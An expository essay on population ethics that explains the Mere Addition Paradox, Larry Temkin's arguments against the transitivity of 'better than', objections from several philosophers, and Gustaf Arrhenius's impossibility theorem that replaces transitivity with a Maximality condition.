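# Gustaf Arrhenius and Larry Temkin on population paradoxes without transitivity

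## The Mere Addition Paradox and the step that uses transitivity

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with outcomes that differ in how many people live, who they are and how well their lives go. Until the 1970s, moral philosophers, political theorists and economists mostly asked how to share benefits and burdens among a fixed group of people. But decisions about climate, resources or having children can change who is in the group and how large it is. In the Institute for Futures Studies' interview on *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the subject one of the biggest philosophical discoveries of the last fifty years. Many of its findings are paradoxes, sets of moral beliefs that each seem true but cannot all be true.

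Larry Temkin has argued since 1987 that the paradoxes may rest on a mistake about the relation "better than". Most people assume that this relation is transitive, which means that whenever X is better than Y, and Y in turn beats Z, X must also be better than Z. If that assumption is false, the usual proofs of the paradoxes fail. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), Gustaf Arrhenius replies that the contradictions arise even without transitivity, both for the value of outcomes and for right and wrong choices.

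### Welfare, populations and rankings

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. For Arrhenius, a life has neutral welfare if its welfare equals that of a life with no good or bad components. Lives above that level have positive welfare, or are worth living, and lives below it have negative welfare. A hedonist would set the neutral level at a life without pleasure or pain. Someone who thinks satisfied desires make a life go well would set it elsewhere, but the paradox arises either way.

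In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) defines a population as a finite set of lives in a possible world. A population axiology ranks all possible populations by the relation "at least as good as". The ranking may have gaps, where neither of two populations is at least as good as the other, but by definition it must be transitive. Anyone who gives up transitivity therefore needs a looser notion of an axiology.

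The conditions that produce the paradox all include the qualification "other things being equal". The populations being compared must be roughly equal in every respect, apart from welfare, that might plausibly affect their value, such as whether people get what they deserve. As Arrhenius (2017) points out in *Précis Population Ethics*, the problem therefore concerns every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal, including theories that also value other things.

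### Three judgements

Arrhenius draws his populations as blocks, with width showing the number of people and height showing their welfare. He gives no numbers. In the numbers used here, which fit his description, a welfare of 90 or 91 means an excellent life, and 1 or 2 means a life barely worth living.

| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
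| A′∪B | 100 people at 91 and 10,000 at 1 | 19,100 | about 1.89 |
| C | 10,100 people at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |

The name A′∪B stands for the union of two groups, the 100 well-off people in A′ and the 10,000 badly-off people in B.

The first comparison is between A and A′∪B, which replaces A's 100 people at 90 with 100 people at 91 and adds 10,000 others with lives worth living. Many people would call that an improvement. Dominance Addition is the general principle that making everyone in a population better off and adding any number of lives worth living makes the outcome better. Strictly, the better-off group only has to be the same size as the original population, so the 100 people in A′ need not be the 100 people in A.

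The next comparison is between A′∪B and C, which both contain 10,100 people. In C, each of the 10,000 worst-off people has one unit more, a gain of 10,000, and each of the 100 best-off has 89 units less, a loss of 8,900. So C has a higher total and average, and it is perfectly equal. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism holds that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare, so C is better than A′∪B. Arrhenius cites several philosophers and economists who think this condition is close to undeniable, including the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who called it "extremely compelling". Arrhenius grants that there are reasons to reject it. Readers who hesitate will probably do so because the move to C eliminates every excellent life and leaves everyone with a life barely worth living.

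In the remaining comparison, between A and C, most people prefer A, with its 100 excellent lives. Preferring C moves towards what the British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is some population with very low positive welfare that is better. This conclusion follows from total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another exactly when it contains more welfare in total. On that view C is better than A because its total welfare is 20,200 and A's is 9,000, and even 9,001 people at welfare 1 would be better than A. If the people in A were better off or more numerous, a larger population at welfare 1 would still be better.

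Arrhenius excludes the Repugnant Conclusion with a condition called Quality, which says that at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is better than any population with very low positive welfare. This is slightly stronger than denying the Repugnant Conclusion, because one could deny that C is better than A and still hold that the two are equally good, or that neither is at least as good as the other. Arrhenius chose the stronger wording for simplicity, and it yields the third judgement, that A is better than C.

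Quality does not specify which excellent population has this special standing. The example assumes that A does, but if 100 people are too few, the argument also works with larger populations. A could instead contain a million people at 90, and A′ a million at 91. With the B-people at 1 and everyone in C at 2, the average in C exceeds the average in A′∪B when B has more than 89 people for each person in A′. B therefore needs more than 89 million people, and Dominance Addition allows adding any number.

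### From a cycle to a contradiction

The three judgements form a cycle: A′∪B is better than A, C is better than A′∪B, and A is better than C. This is not yet a contradiction, because each judgement compares a different pair of populations and none is the negation of another. Many relations can form cycles. In a football league, for example, one team can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first, without any inconsistency in the results.

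Transitivity turns the cycle into a contradiction. C is better than A′∪B, and A′∪B is better than A, so by transitivity C is better than A. But A is better than C, which implies that C is not better than A.

The same reasoning also gives a direct argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. It can start with any perfectly equal population of excellent lives. The first step improves those lives a little and adds enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The second step gives everyone the same low level of welfare, slightly above the previous average. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final population is better than the first. Dominance Addition, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and transitivity are therefore jointly incompatible with Quality. Without transitivity, the two steps do not establish how the final population compares with the first.

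### Parfit's paradox and Ng's

Parfit's own Mere Addition Paradox is a little different. "Mere addition" means adding people with lives worth living while the original group stays as it was. Arrhenius (2000) gives a plain-language version close to that pattern in *Future Generations*, his doctoral thesis at Uppsala. The first claim is that a small, excellent future is better than a large, poor one. The second is that a mixed future, which has the excellent lives plus many poor ones, is not worse than the small, excellent future. The third is that the large, poor future, in which everyone is equally well off, is not worse than the mixed one. Arrhenius reads Parfit as denying the second claim and perhaps also the third.

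In the 2022 version, the original group also gains, from 90 to 91 in the running figures, and the two steps lead to something "better" instead of something "not worse". This makes the logic cleaner because the two steps can be linked as long as "better than" is transitive. "Not worse than" can fail to be transitive even when "better than" is. If some populations are incomparable in value, X can be not worse than Y, and Y not worse than Z, while X is worse than Z.

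Arrhenius says that his assumptions are stronger than Parfit's in some respects and weaker in others, and that his version is similar to one Ng published in 1989. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson published a formal proof in 1991, using slightly stronger assumptions than Ng's.

Arrhenius uses the Mere Addition Paradox because it is short and well known. He has proved other theorems from logically weaker conditions, meaning conditions that commit their holder to less, and contradictions derived from such conditions are harder to escape. But those proofs are much more complicated and would obscure the point about transitivity. He also holds that if the simple paradox can be derived without transitivity, the complicated ones can too. Since the simple case is there to show how the argument works, it would be a mistake to judge the whole project by the plausibility of Dominance Addition.

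### The chapter and the missing book

The argument took more than twenty years to reach its present form. Arrhenius's 2000 thesis already contained a chapter on normative theory, the theory of right and wrong choices, with two impossibility theorems. In *The Paradoxes Of Future Generations And Normative Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) asked whether the paradoxes about value carry over to normative theories or disappear once one stops ranking outcomes. The 2022 chapter is an extended and extensively revised version of that paper. In it, Arrhenius presents the theorem about value without transitivity as a corollary of his work on choices. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had asked him why the proof about value should need transitivity if the proof about choices does not.

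Arrhenius is also one of the four editors of the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, where the chapter appeared. BookCurl's contents list for the handbook has Temkin's "Population Ethics: Lessons Learned, Some Implications, and Problems Remaining" as chapter 7 and Arrhenius's contribution as chapter 8.

For the exact conditions and their defence, Arrhenius repeatedly refers readers to a book, *Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations*, which has apparently not appeared. Oxford University Press has had it in preparation for a long time. Academia Europaea's *Gustaf Arrhenius*, a publication list last changed in October 2013, gives it as forthcoming in 2014. Grill (2015) cited the manuscript, Arrhenius wrote a précis of it in 2017, and it was still forthcoming when the Handbook came out in 2022. *Population ethics under risk*, by Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025), also cites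 it as forthcoming, but the article dates from 2023, before its journal issue, and its references may be that old. Arrhenius's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, is better evidence, since in June 2026 it included the edited Handbook but not this book. Until the book appears, the thesis and the 2011 paper are the places to look for exact statements of the conditions.

### Ways out

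Since the three conditions and transitivity cannot all be true, at least one must be false. Dominance Addition is the one usually doubted, and Arrhenius concedes that it is the least secure. One might object that A′∪B is worse than A because it contains inequality and A contains none, or because the B-people deserve better lives than they get. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare would also reject the condition, since the average falls from 90 to about 1.89. Arrhenius replies that much weaker conditions can replace it. One of them requires, roughly, only that adding some number of horrible lives be worse than adding lives worth living. Someone who rejects Dominance Addition therefore avoids this paradox but must still deal with the others.

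Others, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, have argued for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and giving up Quality. This position is respectable, but Arrhenius points out that those who reach it through total utilitarianism must accept more than the Repugnant Conclusion. If 100 people suffer terribly, at −90 each, while 18,001 others live at 1, the total is 9,001, so a total utilitarian must rank this population above A. Someone can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and refuse this further step, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness, but would still find it hard to reject the conditions of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem.

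One could also stop ranking outcomes and speak only of right and wrong choices. Someone might hold that one ought to choose C when the only alternative is A′∪B, and A when the only alternative is C or when all three are available. These verdicts are consistent, because the right choice can depend on which alternatives are available. David Boonin, who has defended such a solution, thinks it removes the moral significance of the paradox about value. Arrhenius agrees that solving the paradox about choices would have that effect, but denies that it is any easier to solve than the paradox about value.

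Temkin, like Stuart Rachels, suggests keeping all three judgements and dropping transitivity. Philosophers such as John Broome think this is impossible because they take transitivity to be part of what "better than" means. Temkin thinks the considerations relevant to comparing two outcomes may differ from one pair to the next. If they do, a cycle need not be a sign of confused thinking. Dropping transitivity removes the contradiction but leaves the cycle, which is awkward for anyone who has to choose among all three populations. Whichever one they choose, another would have been better, since A′∪B is better than A, C is better than A′∪B, and A is better than C.

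## Temkin's case against the transitivity of "better than"

Temkin first used the Mere Addition Paradox to argue that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. He later added arguments that use long series of small changes and do not depend on population ethics.

### When inequality counts

In *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, Temkin (1987) argued that Parfit's assumptions seem to have a radical consequence for the notion of "better than". The argument depends on who lives in each outcome, which Dominance Addition ignores. So assume that the 100 people in A′ are the same people as in A, and that C contains the same 10,100 people as A′∪B.

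A′∪B is very unequal, but its badly-off people would otherwise never have existed, their lives are worth living, and they take nothing from anyone. Many people therefore think that the inequality is no objection when A′∪B is compared with A. Temkin treats concern for the worst-off in the same way. He thinks it is usually regrettable if the worst-off do worse in one outcome than in another, but not if the difference comes only from adding people with lives worth living. Without these two objections, A′∪B seems better than A.

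Inequality does count between A′∪B and C, because the same people exist in both, so the 10,000 people at 1 have an alternative in which they live and do better. Equality and concern for the worst-off therefore favour C, as does total welfare. In *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, Persson (2014) thinks it reasonable to judge that these considerations outweigh the loss of the excellent lives.

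Equality is again irrelevant when comparing A and C, because everyone within each population is equally well off. Most people judge C to be worse because it lacks A's excellent lives.

Some invented scores show how this produces a cycle. Suppose A scores 10 and C scores 9 in every comparison. A′∪B scores 12 against A, where its inequality does not count, and 8 against C, where it does. Then A′∪B beats A by 12 to 10, C beats A′∪B by 9 to 8, and A beats C by 10 to 9. There would be no cycle if A′∪B had the same score in both comparisons, since it would rank first with 12 or last with 8.

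Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, objects that Temkin conflates two explanations of why the inequality in A′∪B might be harmless: that it came about by adding people, or that the alternative is A. These are easy to confuse in the paradox, where A is both the starting point and the alternative. But if the origin is what matters, A′∪B has the same value beside C as beside A, and transitivity is preserved. The value changes only if the alternative itself makes the difference. Dancy's distinction is a good one, but it does not resolve the paradox, because someone who explains the harmlessness by origin and keeps all three judgements still faces the original contradiction. For this reason, Dancy ends up close to Temkin.

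### Effects on particular people

Temkin finds the same pattern in the idea that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), an article that condenses his 2012 book of the same name, he states a version called the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, one should make the people who will exist anyway as well off as possible and ignore people whose existence depends on the choice, except to avoid harming them. Someone whose existence depends on the choice is harmed only if some available outcome would have been better for that same person.

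Suppose that in one outcome, Start, 10 billion people live at level 1,000. In Gain, these people live at 1,100 and 10 billion new people live at 800. In Sacrifice, the original people live at 800 and the same 10 billion new people live at 1,100. All these lives are well worth living.

If Start and Gain are the only options, Gain is better, because the original people gain 100 units each and the new people suffer no harm. If Start and Sacrifice are the only options, Start is better, because the original people would lose 200 units each and adding happy people does not make up for that. By transitivity, Gain should be better than Sacrifice. But in a choice between those two, the new group exists either way, so its interests count fully. Each outcome has one group at 1,100 and one at 800, so the two outcomes seem equally good. Transitivity therefore fails, although the three comparisons do not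 form a cycle.

Temkin admits that the Narrow Person-Affecting View gives implausible answers in many other cases. One is Parfit's Non-Identity Problem, in which a choice affects who will exist and so may be worse for nobody. But his argument only requires that the view be relevant to some comparisons.

For readers who would drop the view entirely, Temkin has an example with infinitely many people. In one outcome their welfare levels are −1, −2, −3 and so on, and in another they are −11, −12, −13 and so on. The first outcome seems at least as good. But if everyone in the second would also exist in the first, ten units worse off (the person at −11 would be at −21, for instance), then the second looks better, because it is better for everyone in it and spares twenty other people a miserable life. So it seems to matter who the people are. Many principles that work well in finite cases fail in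 infinite ones, so this is weaker evidence than an equally clear finite case would be. Still, although Kagan (2015) is mostly not inclined to give up transitivity, in *The Costs of Transitivity* he singles out one of Temkin's examples involving infinity as particularly troubling.

### From torture to mosquito bites

Temkin's other main argument appeared in 1996 and takes up much of his 2012 book. It is a "spectrum argument", a type of argument that Stuart Rachels devised in 1993 after reading Temkin's first article.

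Temkin asks his audiences two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the shorter, slightly worse pain. The second is which of two very long lives would be better. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the victim afterwards forgets and which leaves no lasting damage. The other contains sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life with sixteen bites, however long the lives are. In one audience of about forty, everyone preferred the shorter pain and all but one preferred the life without torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked agree. This evidence comes from shows of hands at lectures, but few philosophers would dispute that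 the answers are common.

The answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. Imagine a hundred lives, each with the same fifteen bites a month plus some extra pain. From each life to the next, the extra pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The intensities are invented.

| Life | Intensity of the extra pain | Duration | Intensity × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (torture) | 2 years | 200 |
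| 2 | 99 | 4 years | 396 |
| 3 | 98 | 8 years | 784 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 100 | 1 (like one extra bite a month) | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ years | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Life 1 is better than life 2, life 2 is better than life 3, and so on up to life 100. By transitivity, life 1 is better than life 100. But life 1 contains two years of torture, and life 100 contains nothing worse than an extra mosquito bite a month.

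Nobody can really imagine 10³⁰ years, and *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, by Carlson, quotes a version by Rachels that runs to 10⁵⁰. Temkin therefore also gives versions with many people living at the same time. In *Rethinking the Good*, a review of Temkin's book, Kraut describes one about depression. Ten people with very severe depression is a better outcome than fifty, or if necessary two thousand, with slightly less severe depression. Repeating the step leads to an enormous number of people who feel pretty down once a month, which seems better than the ten severe cases.

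In the population version, as Persson describes it, each population has twice as many people as the one before and slightly lower welfare. Each step seems an improvement, and the series ends with a vast population of lives barely worth living. Everyone within a population is equally well off, so inequality gives no reason to deny that a step is an improvement.

In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) says the argument only superficially resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so that a man with no hair is not bald. That puzzle relies on a vague word and on differences too small to notice, whereas people can see the difference between neighbouring lives in the spectrum and clearly prefer one to the other. Kraut thinks Temkin succeeds completely on this point.

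### Two views of value

Temkin thinks that whether these examples could be real failures of transitivity depends on what determines how good an outcome is. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. One can therefore score each outcome by itself and then compare the scores. If X's score is higher than Y's and Y's is higher than Z's, then X's must be higher than Z's, because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. The view also implies that adding a third option cannot change how two outcomes compare.

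On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on which outcome it is compared with. Intensity multiplied by duration may be the right measure for two neighbouring lives in the spectrum, but for the two ends, what matters may be that torture ruins part of someone's life while an extra mosquito bite hardly affects it. The resulting judgements might still be transitive, but there is no reason to expect them to be.

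Temkin does not object if Broome and others use "better than" so that it is transitive by definition. But he thinks there is a more important sense, in which "X is better than Y" means that there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank X as more desirable, given everything relevant to comparing the two. Whether this relation is transitive depends on which factors are relevant to which comparisons, and we cannot settle that by definition.

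### How far Temkin goes

For many years Temkin claimed that "better than" is not transitive. He has since withdrawn this, calling his earlier claims "too strong, and hence misleading". He now regards his arguments as impossibility results, which show that several beliefs, including transitivity, cannot all be true.

In the spectrum argument, two views together conflict with transitivity. Temkin's First Standard View is that a pain is generally better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer. Someone who rejects this must say that somewhere in the series, a slightly milder pain is no worse even though it lasts twice as long, or five times, or a thousand times. The Second Standard View is that a pain with a serious effect on someone's life is generally worse than a trivial pain of virtually any duration. Rejecting it means preferring two years of torture to enough mosquito bites. Temkin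 compares himself to a juggler who cannot keep all the balls in the air and lets another fall each time he catches one that is about to hit the ground.

Temkin argues that transitivity conflicts with beliefs that are as hard to give up, and that nobody can dismiss the conflict by appealing to the meaning of "better", but he does not reject transitivity. Kraut goes further. He thinks the claim that transitivity is a necessary truth is more doubtful than either Standard View, because each Standard View is only about some trade-offs, while transitivity is supposed to hold without exception.

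Some writers use "intransitive" for a relation that is never transitive, such as "is the mother of". So Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, prefers "nontransitive" for a relation that is not always transitive, and notes that Temkin uses "intransitive" in yet another sense in his 2012 book. Temkin uses "intransitivity" in his titles, but he also uses "nontransitivity" in his reply to Persson. In both cases the claim is only that the transitivity of "better than" sometimes fails.

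Temkin also distinguishes between transitivity failing and transitivity failing to apply. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is older than Carl, nothing follows about Ann and Carl, but this is not a counterexample to the transitivity of "taller than". Perhaps "better than" likewise stands for different relations in different comparisons. Temkin thinks this defence might keep the axiom technically true, but that the practical and theoretical difficulties would be much the same as if it were false.

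### Objections

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends transitivity partly by appeal to what "better" means. He takes it to mean "having a higher degree of goodness", and he thinks a thing's degree of goodness depends only on that thing. His definition therefore assumes the Internal Aspects View, and Temkin's answer to Broome applies to it.

Huemer has another argument that is harder to answer. Suppose someone must suffer either all the odd-numbered pains in the table or all the even-numbered ones. If we pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 99 with 100, the even-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the even-numbered collection seems worse. But if we pair 100 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 98 with 99, the odd-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the odd-numbered collection seems worse, and the two collections cannot each be worse than the other.

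The argument assumes that a collection is worse if each of its parts is worse. Temkin has an example that casts doubt on some principles of this kind. In one world, everyone spends a day in Hell and then eternity in Heaven, while in another, everyone spends a day in Heaven and then eternity in Hell. New people arrive so fast that, on every day after the first, newcomers outnumber the rest by two to one. The world with eternal Hell is better on each day, because most people alive are on their day in Heaven, but it is far worse for each person. So a world can be better at every moment and still be worse. But this example requires endless days and endless people, whereas Huemer's requires only a hundred pains, so it does not seem a sufficient answer.

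Huemer also argues that people get the spectrum wrong because they judge how bad something is by how strongly they feel about it, and their feelings do not grow in proportion to large numbers. A billion years of discomfort does not feel a thousand times worse than a million years. Temkin responds to people who distrust these judgements with more examples. Most people, for instance, would not let an innocent person suffer years of agony so that others could each have one lick of a lollipop, however many licks there were. This does not help much, since the lollipop judgement also involves huge numbers and could contain the same mistake. Gain and Sacrifice are better evidence against Huemer's explanation, because the verdicts there would be the same with ten people in each group as with ten billion.

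Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that "better than" can be transitive even if value depends on the alternatives. In that case "better than" is incomplete until one says which outcomes are available, and the proper test of transitivity keeps that set fixed. Temkin's three judgements about the Mere Addition Paradox come from three different sets, since each assumes that only the two outcomes being compared are available. With all three available, A or C might be best, and there would be no cycle.

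This works only if the verdicts change when a third outcome becomes available. Someone who thinks C is better than A′∪B whatever else is available, and likewise for the other pairs, still has a cycle among the three. If the verdicts do change, A′∪B can be better than A when only those two are available and worse than A once C is added. Temkin would object that comparisons then no longer carry over from one choice to another. Handfield thinks Temkin overrates the benefit of being able to carry them over. For Handfield, it matters more that in any given choice at least one option is not worse than any other, which transitivity within a fixed set guarantees.

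Muñoz objects that the Internal Aspects View does not guarantee transitivity either, because an outcome's fixed score could have several parts. Suppose three outcomes score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) for three people, and that an outcome is better if it is better for most of them. Then (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3), which beats (1, 3, 2), which beats (3, 2, 1), so the ranking is cyclic even though each outcome's score stays the same in every comparison.

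As Muñoz says, majority rule is a poor theory of value, because it ignores how much better or worse off each person is. But a more plausible rule also produces a cycle in the population spectrum. Suppose average welfare falls one unit at a time from 100 to 1 across a hundred populations, each ten times the size of the one before. If the averages of two populations differ by less than 99, the one with the higher total welfare is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. Each population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last.

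Persson had already argued, in a different way, that internal features could produce nontransitivity, and Temkin's reply to him also applies fairly well to Muñoz's rule. Temkin would welcome such a result, since it would make the conflict with transitivity even harder to escape. But he doubts that the features would really be internal, because people who attend to different aspects of an outcome depending on the alternative are judging it comparatively. Muñoz would answer that the total is always a good feature of a population, and that a large gap in average welfare only stops it from deciding the comparison. They seem to disagree mostly about what to call "internal". Majority rule is the clearer case for Muñoz, since every part of the score counts equally in every comparison. So a defender of transitivity has to say something about how the parts of an outcome's value combine, not only that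 its value is fixed.

Oscar Horta's *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) defends that view and suggests that Temkin's arguments may instead be a reason to doubt moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks.

### What Temkin fears for practical reason

In 1987 Temkin was mainly worried about consequentialist reasoning, on which people should bring about the best available outcome, because no outcome is best when the available outcomes form a cycle. By 1996, and again in his 2012 book, he was worried about practical reason generally.

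Transitivity matters partly because it is a premise of expected utility theory, which underlies game theory, decision theory and much of economics. Temkin also thinks that people rely on it all the time without noticing. Someone choosing among seven cars might test two, discard the worse, compare the winner with a third, and continue until one is left after six comparisons. Discarding a car is safe only if it cannot be better than a car that beats the one it lost to. If A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, this condition fails, and the final choice may depend only on the order of the test drives.

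Temkin claims to have faced a cycle when choosing a fireplace for his home. Buying an $800 fireplace for one room seemed better than having no fireplace. A double-sided one for $1,100, which would also heat the study, seemed worth the extra $300. But $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace, so having no fireplace seemed better than buying the double-sided one. Kraut finds it easier to believe that Temkin lacked information, such as how often he would use the fireplace, than that the options really formed a cycle.

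Kraut also doubts that real cycles would be a disaster. People already have to make painful choices between equally good options, and someone facing a cycle could fall back on a second-best standard that does give a ranking. That may be good enough in the fireplace case, but it helps less with A, A′∪B and C, because ranking by total welfare puts C first and ranking by average welfare puts A first. Choosing a fallback would mean first deciding between total and average welfare, which is close to the original question.

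## Arrhenius's theorem about value without transitivity

Cycles cause particular trouble for consequentialists. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* defines act-consequentialism as the view that an action is right if no alternative would have a better or incomparable outcome, and wrong otherwise. If someone has to choose among A, A′∪B and C, and the three judgements in the Mere Addition Paradox are true, then every choice is wrong, because each population is worse than one of the others.

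The problem also arises for many moral theories that are not purely consequentialist. These theories forbid certain acts, such as breaking promises, whatever the results, and do not require great personal sacrifices, but otherwise judge actions by their outcomes. If the choice among A, A′∪B and C involves no promise or great sacrifice, they too imply that every option is wrong.

### Dilemmas and gaps

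A consequentialist could accept this result and say that the choice is a moral dilemma. Arrhenius finds this reply interesting. Dilemmas are arguably part of moral experience, and it would not be surprising to face one when the alternatives are so grand. The three judgements could still guide choices between two populations, and would even give us a reason to avoid having to choose among all three. Cycles would then threaten practical reason less than Temkin fears.

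Arrhenius nevertheless rejects the reply because he accepts Separate Satisfiability, a principle from the philosopher Jan Österberg, which holds that in every situation the agent has at least one action that would not be wrong. Österberg's version is stronger, since it requires an action that would be right. Österberg tried to derive it from the idea that "ought" implies "can". Roughly, if every action is wrong, the agent ought to avoid each of them, and so ought to avoid them all, which is impossible. But this assumes that someone who ought to do each of several things ought to do all of them together, which Arrhenius notes is controversial.

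He therefore relies mostly on the intuition that it should be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. People who believe in moral dilemmas may not share this intuition, and might point to someone who has made two incompatible promises and must break one. Arrhenius can allow for such cases by limiting the principle to agents who have not already acted wrongly. This weaker principle is more plausible, and it still covers the paradox, which doesn't depend on earlier wrongdoing.

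Another option is to say that an action is wrong only if it is not right and some alternative is right. Arrhenius calls this Incomplete Act-Consequentialism. Since no action is right in the choice among A, A′∪B and C, none is wrong either. A consequentialist could say that moral theory provides no guidance in such cases.

This version fails if there is also a terrible fourth option, H, in which 10,100 people live at −90. H is clearly worse than the other three, so choosing it would be wrong. But A, A′∪B and C still form a cycle, so this version implies that no action is right and therefore that choosing H is not wrong. The theory gives more plausible results when the fourth option is better than the other three. If it were 10,100 people at 95, choosing it would be right and choosing anything else would be wrong.

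A more careful rule could forbid H and permit the other three. Arrhenius says there are promising proposals for handling cycles in the theory of rational choice. He does not examine them, because he thinks his theorem about right and wrong choices shows that all of them must be deficient in some way. His theorem about value concerns the prior question of whether a plausible ranking could have such a cycle at all.

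### The theorem and its proof

Arrhenius replaces the usual transitive axiology with a weak population axiology, which ranks the populations in any finite set by the relation "at least as good as". Every population must be at least as good as itself, but the relation need not be transitive and may leave some pairs unranked. The ranking can also depend on the set, so A′∪B could be better than A when only those two are in the set, and worse than A when C is in it too.

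Arrhenius replaces transitivity with Maximality, the condition that any set of populations contains at least one that is not worse than any other. He considers this the counterpart for value of Separate Satisfiability. If it were false, there would be sets in which, whichever population we picked, we could have picked a better one. Maximality allows incomparable populations and cycles lower down in a ranking. It excludes only top-cycles, which leave every option worse than some other.

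The theorem is that no weak population axiology satisfies Quality, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, Dominance Addition and Maximality. To prove it, assume that one does, and take the set containing A, A′∪B and C.

| Population | Is worse than | Because of |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 people at 90 | A′∪B | Dominance Addition: 100 people have 91 instead of 90, and the 10,000 extra lives are worth living |
| A′∪B: 100 people at 91 and 10,000 at 1 | C | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: C has the same size, perfect equality and an average of 2 instead of about 1.89 |
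| C: 10,100 people at 2 | A | Quality: A's lives are excellent and C's are barely worth living |

Every population in the set is worse than another in the set, so the set violates Maximality, contrary to the assumption. The proof never infers one comparison from two others, so it does not use transitivity.

The proof is short because the first three conditions already produce a top-cycle, and Maximality is just the condition that there are none. The theorem is therefore only as convincing as Maximality.

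### Maximality, acyclicity and transitivity

Acyclicity guarantees Maximality in finite sets. Suppose every population in a finite set were worse than some other in the set. One could then start with any population and keep moving to a better one. Since the set is finite, one would eventually return to a population already visited, completing a cycle, which Acyclicity rules out.

Arrhenius also argues the converse, that if some populations form a cycle, Maximality fails in the set that contains only them. But this assumes that the populations keep their ranking when the other options are removed, which a weak population axiology does not guarantee. A, A′∪B and C could form a cycle when 10,100 people at 95 are also an option, and be equally good when that option is removed. That would violate acyclicity but not Maximality. The theorem does not depend on this step, because its conditions produce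 the cycle directly in the set of three.

Although Arrhenius states Maximality for "any set", it must be restricted to finite sets, like his definition of a weak population axiology. An infinite series of populations could start with 100 people at welfare 90, 101 people at 91 and 102 people at 92. If welfare has no upper limit, Dominance Addition makes each population better than the one before, so every population in the series is worse than another. Yet the ranking has no cycle and can be transitive. Unrestricted Maximality would thus conflict with Dominance Addition even without Quality or Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, and the theorem would show nothing about the paradox. In *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, Kowalczyk (2021) makes the related point that ordinary transitivity helps to secure best options in finite decision problems, but infinite ones need a stronger principle.

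Maximality for finite sets is weaker than transitivity, and it is compatible with one of Temkin's examples, in which Gain is better than Start, Start is better than Sacrifice, and Gain and Sacrifice are equally good. Transitivity fails here, but maximality holds because Gain is not worse than either of the others.

In the spectrum from torture to mosquito bites, by contrast, if Temkin's two Standard Views are true, each life from 2 to 100 is worse than the one before it, and life 1 is worse than life 100. Every life is then worse than some other life, so Maximality is false. Someone who doubts transitivity because of spectrum arguments therefore has the same reason to doubt Maximality.

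### Why every judgement has to be strict

Arrhenius acknowledges that his earlier theorems mostly use "at least as good as", while this one uses "better than". He does not discuss the drawbacks of using "better than", but readers can work them out from his definitions.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, only one of the three judgements has to be strict. Suppose C is at least as good as A′∪B, and A′∪B is at least as good as A. Then C is at least as good as A, which contradicts the judgement that A is better than C.

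With Maximality alone, all three comparisons must be strict, because a population is not worse than one that is only equally good. If A′∪B is only as good as A, then A is not worse than any other population in the set. The same is true of A′∪B if C is only as good as A′∪B, and of C if A is only as good as C.

Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, which is mainly about choices, gives an acyclic ranking in which the small, excellent population ties with the mixed one. Parfit's own paradox, as he restates it in 1996, allows such a tie because the addition only has to be "not worse". Replacing transitivity with Maximality therefore reproduces the version closer to Ng's, in which the addition is an improvement, but not Parfit's.

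It also matters for the more complicated theorems, which Arrhenius expects to survive without transitivity if the simple one does. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) uses five conditions. Only Egalitarian Dominance is stated in terms of "better than". It makes a perfectly equal population better than one of the same size in which everyone has lower welfare. The proof compares five populations in a cycle, using "better than" once and "at least as good as" four times. If Maximality replaces transitivity, there is no contradiction, because the five comparisons make only one of the populations worse than another.

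The other four conditions would therefore have to be strengthened. In some cases the stronger condition is hardly more controversial. For example, one condition says that adding people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding people with negative welfare, and few who accept this would object to saying that it is better. But each condition has to be checked separately.

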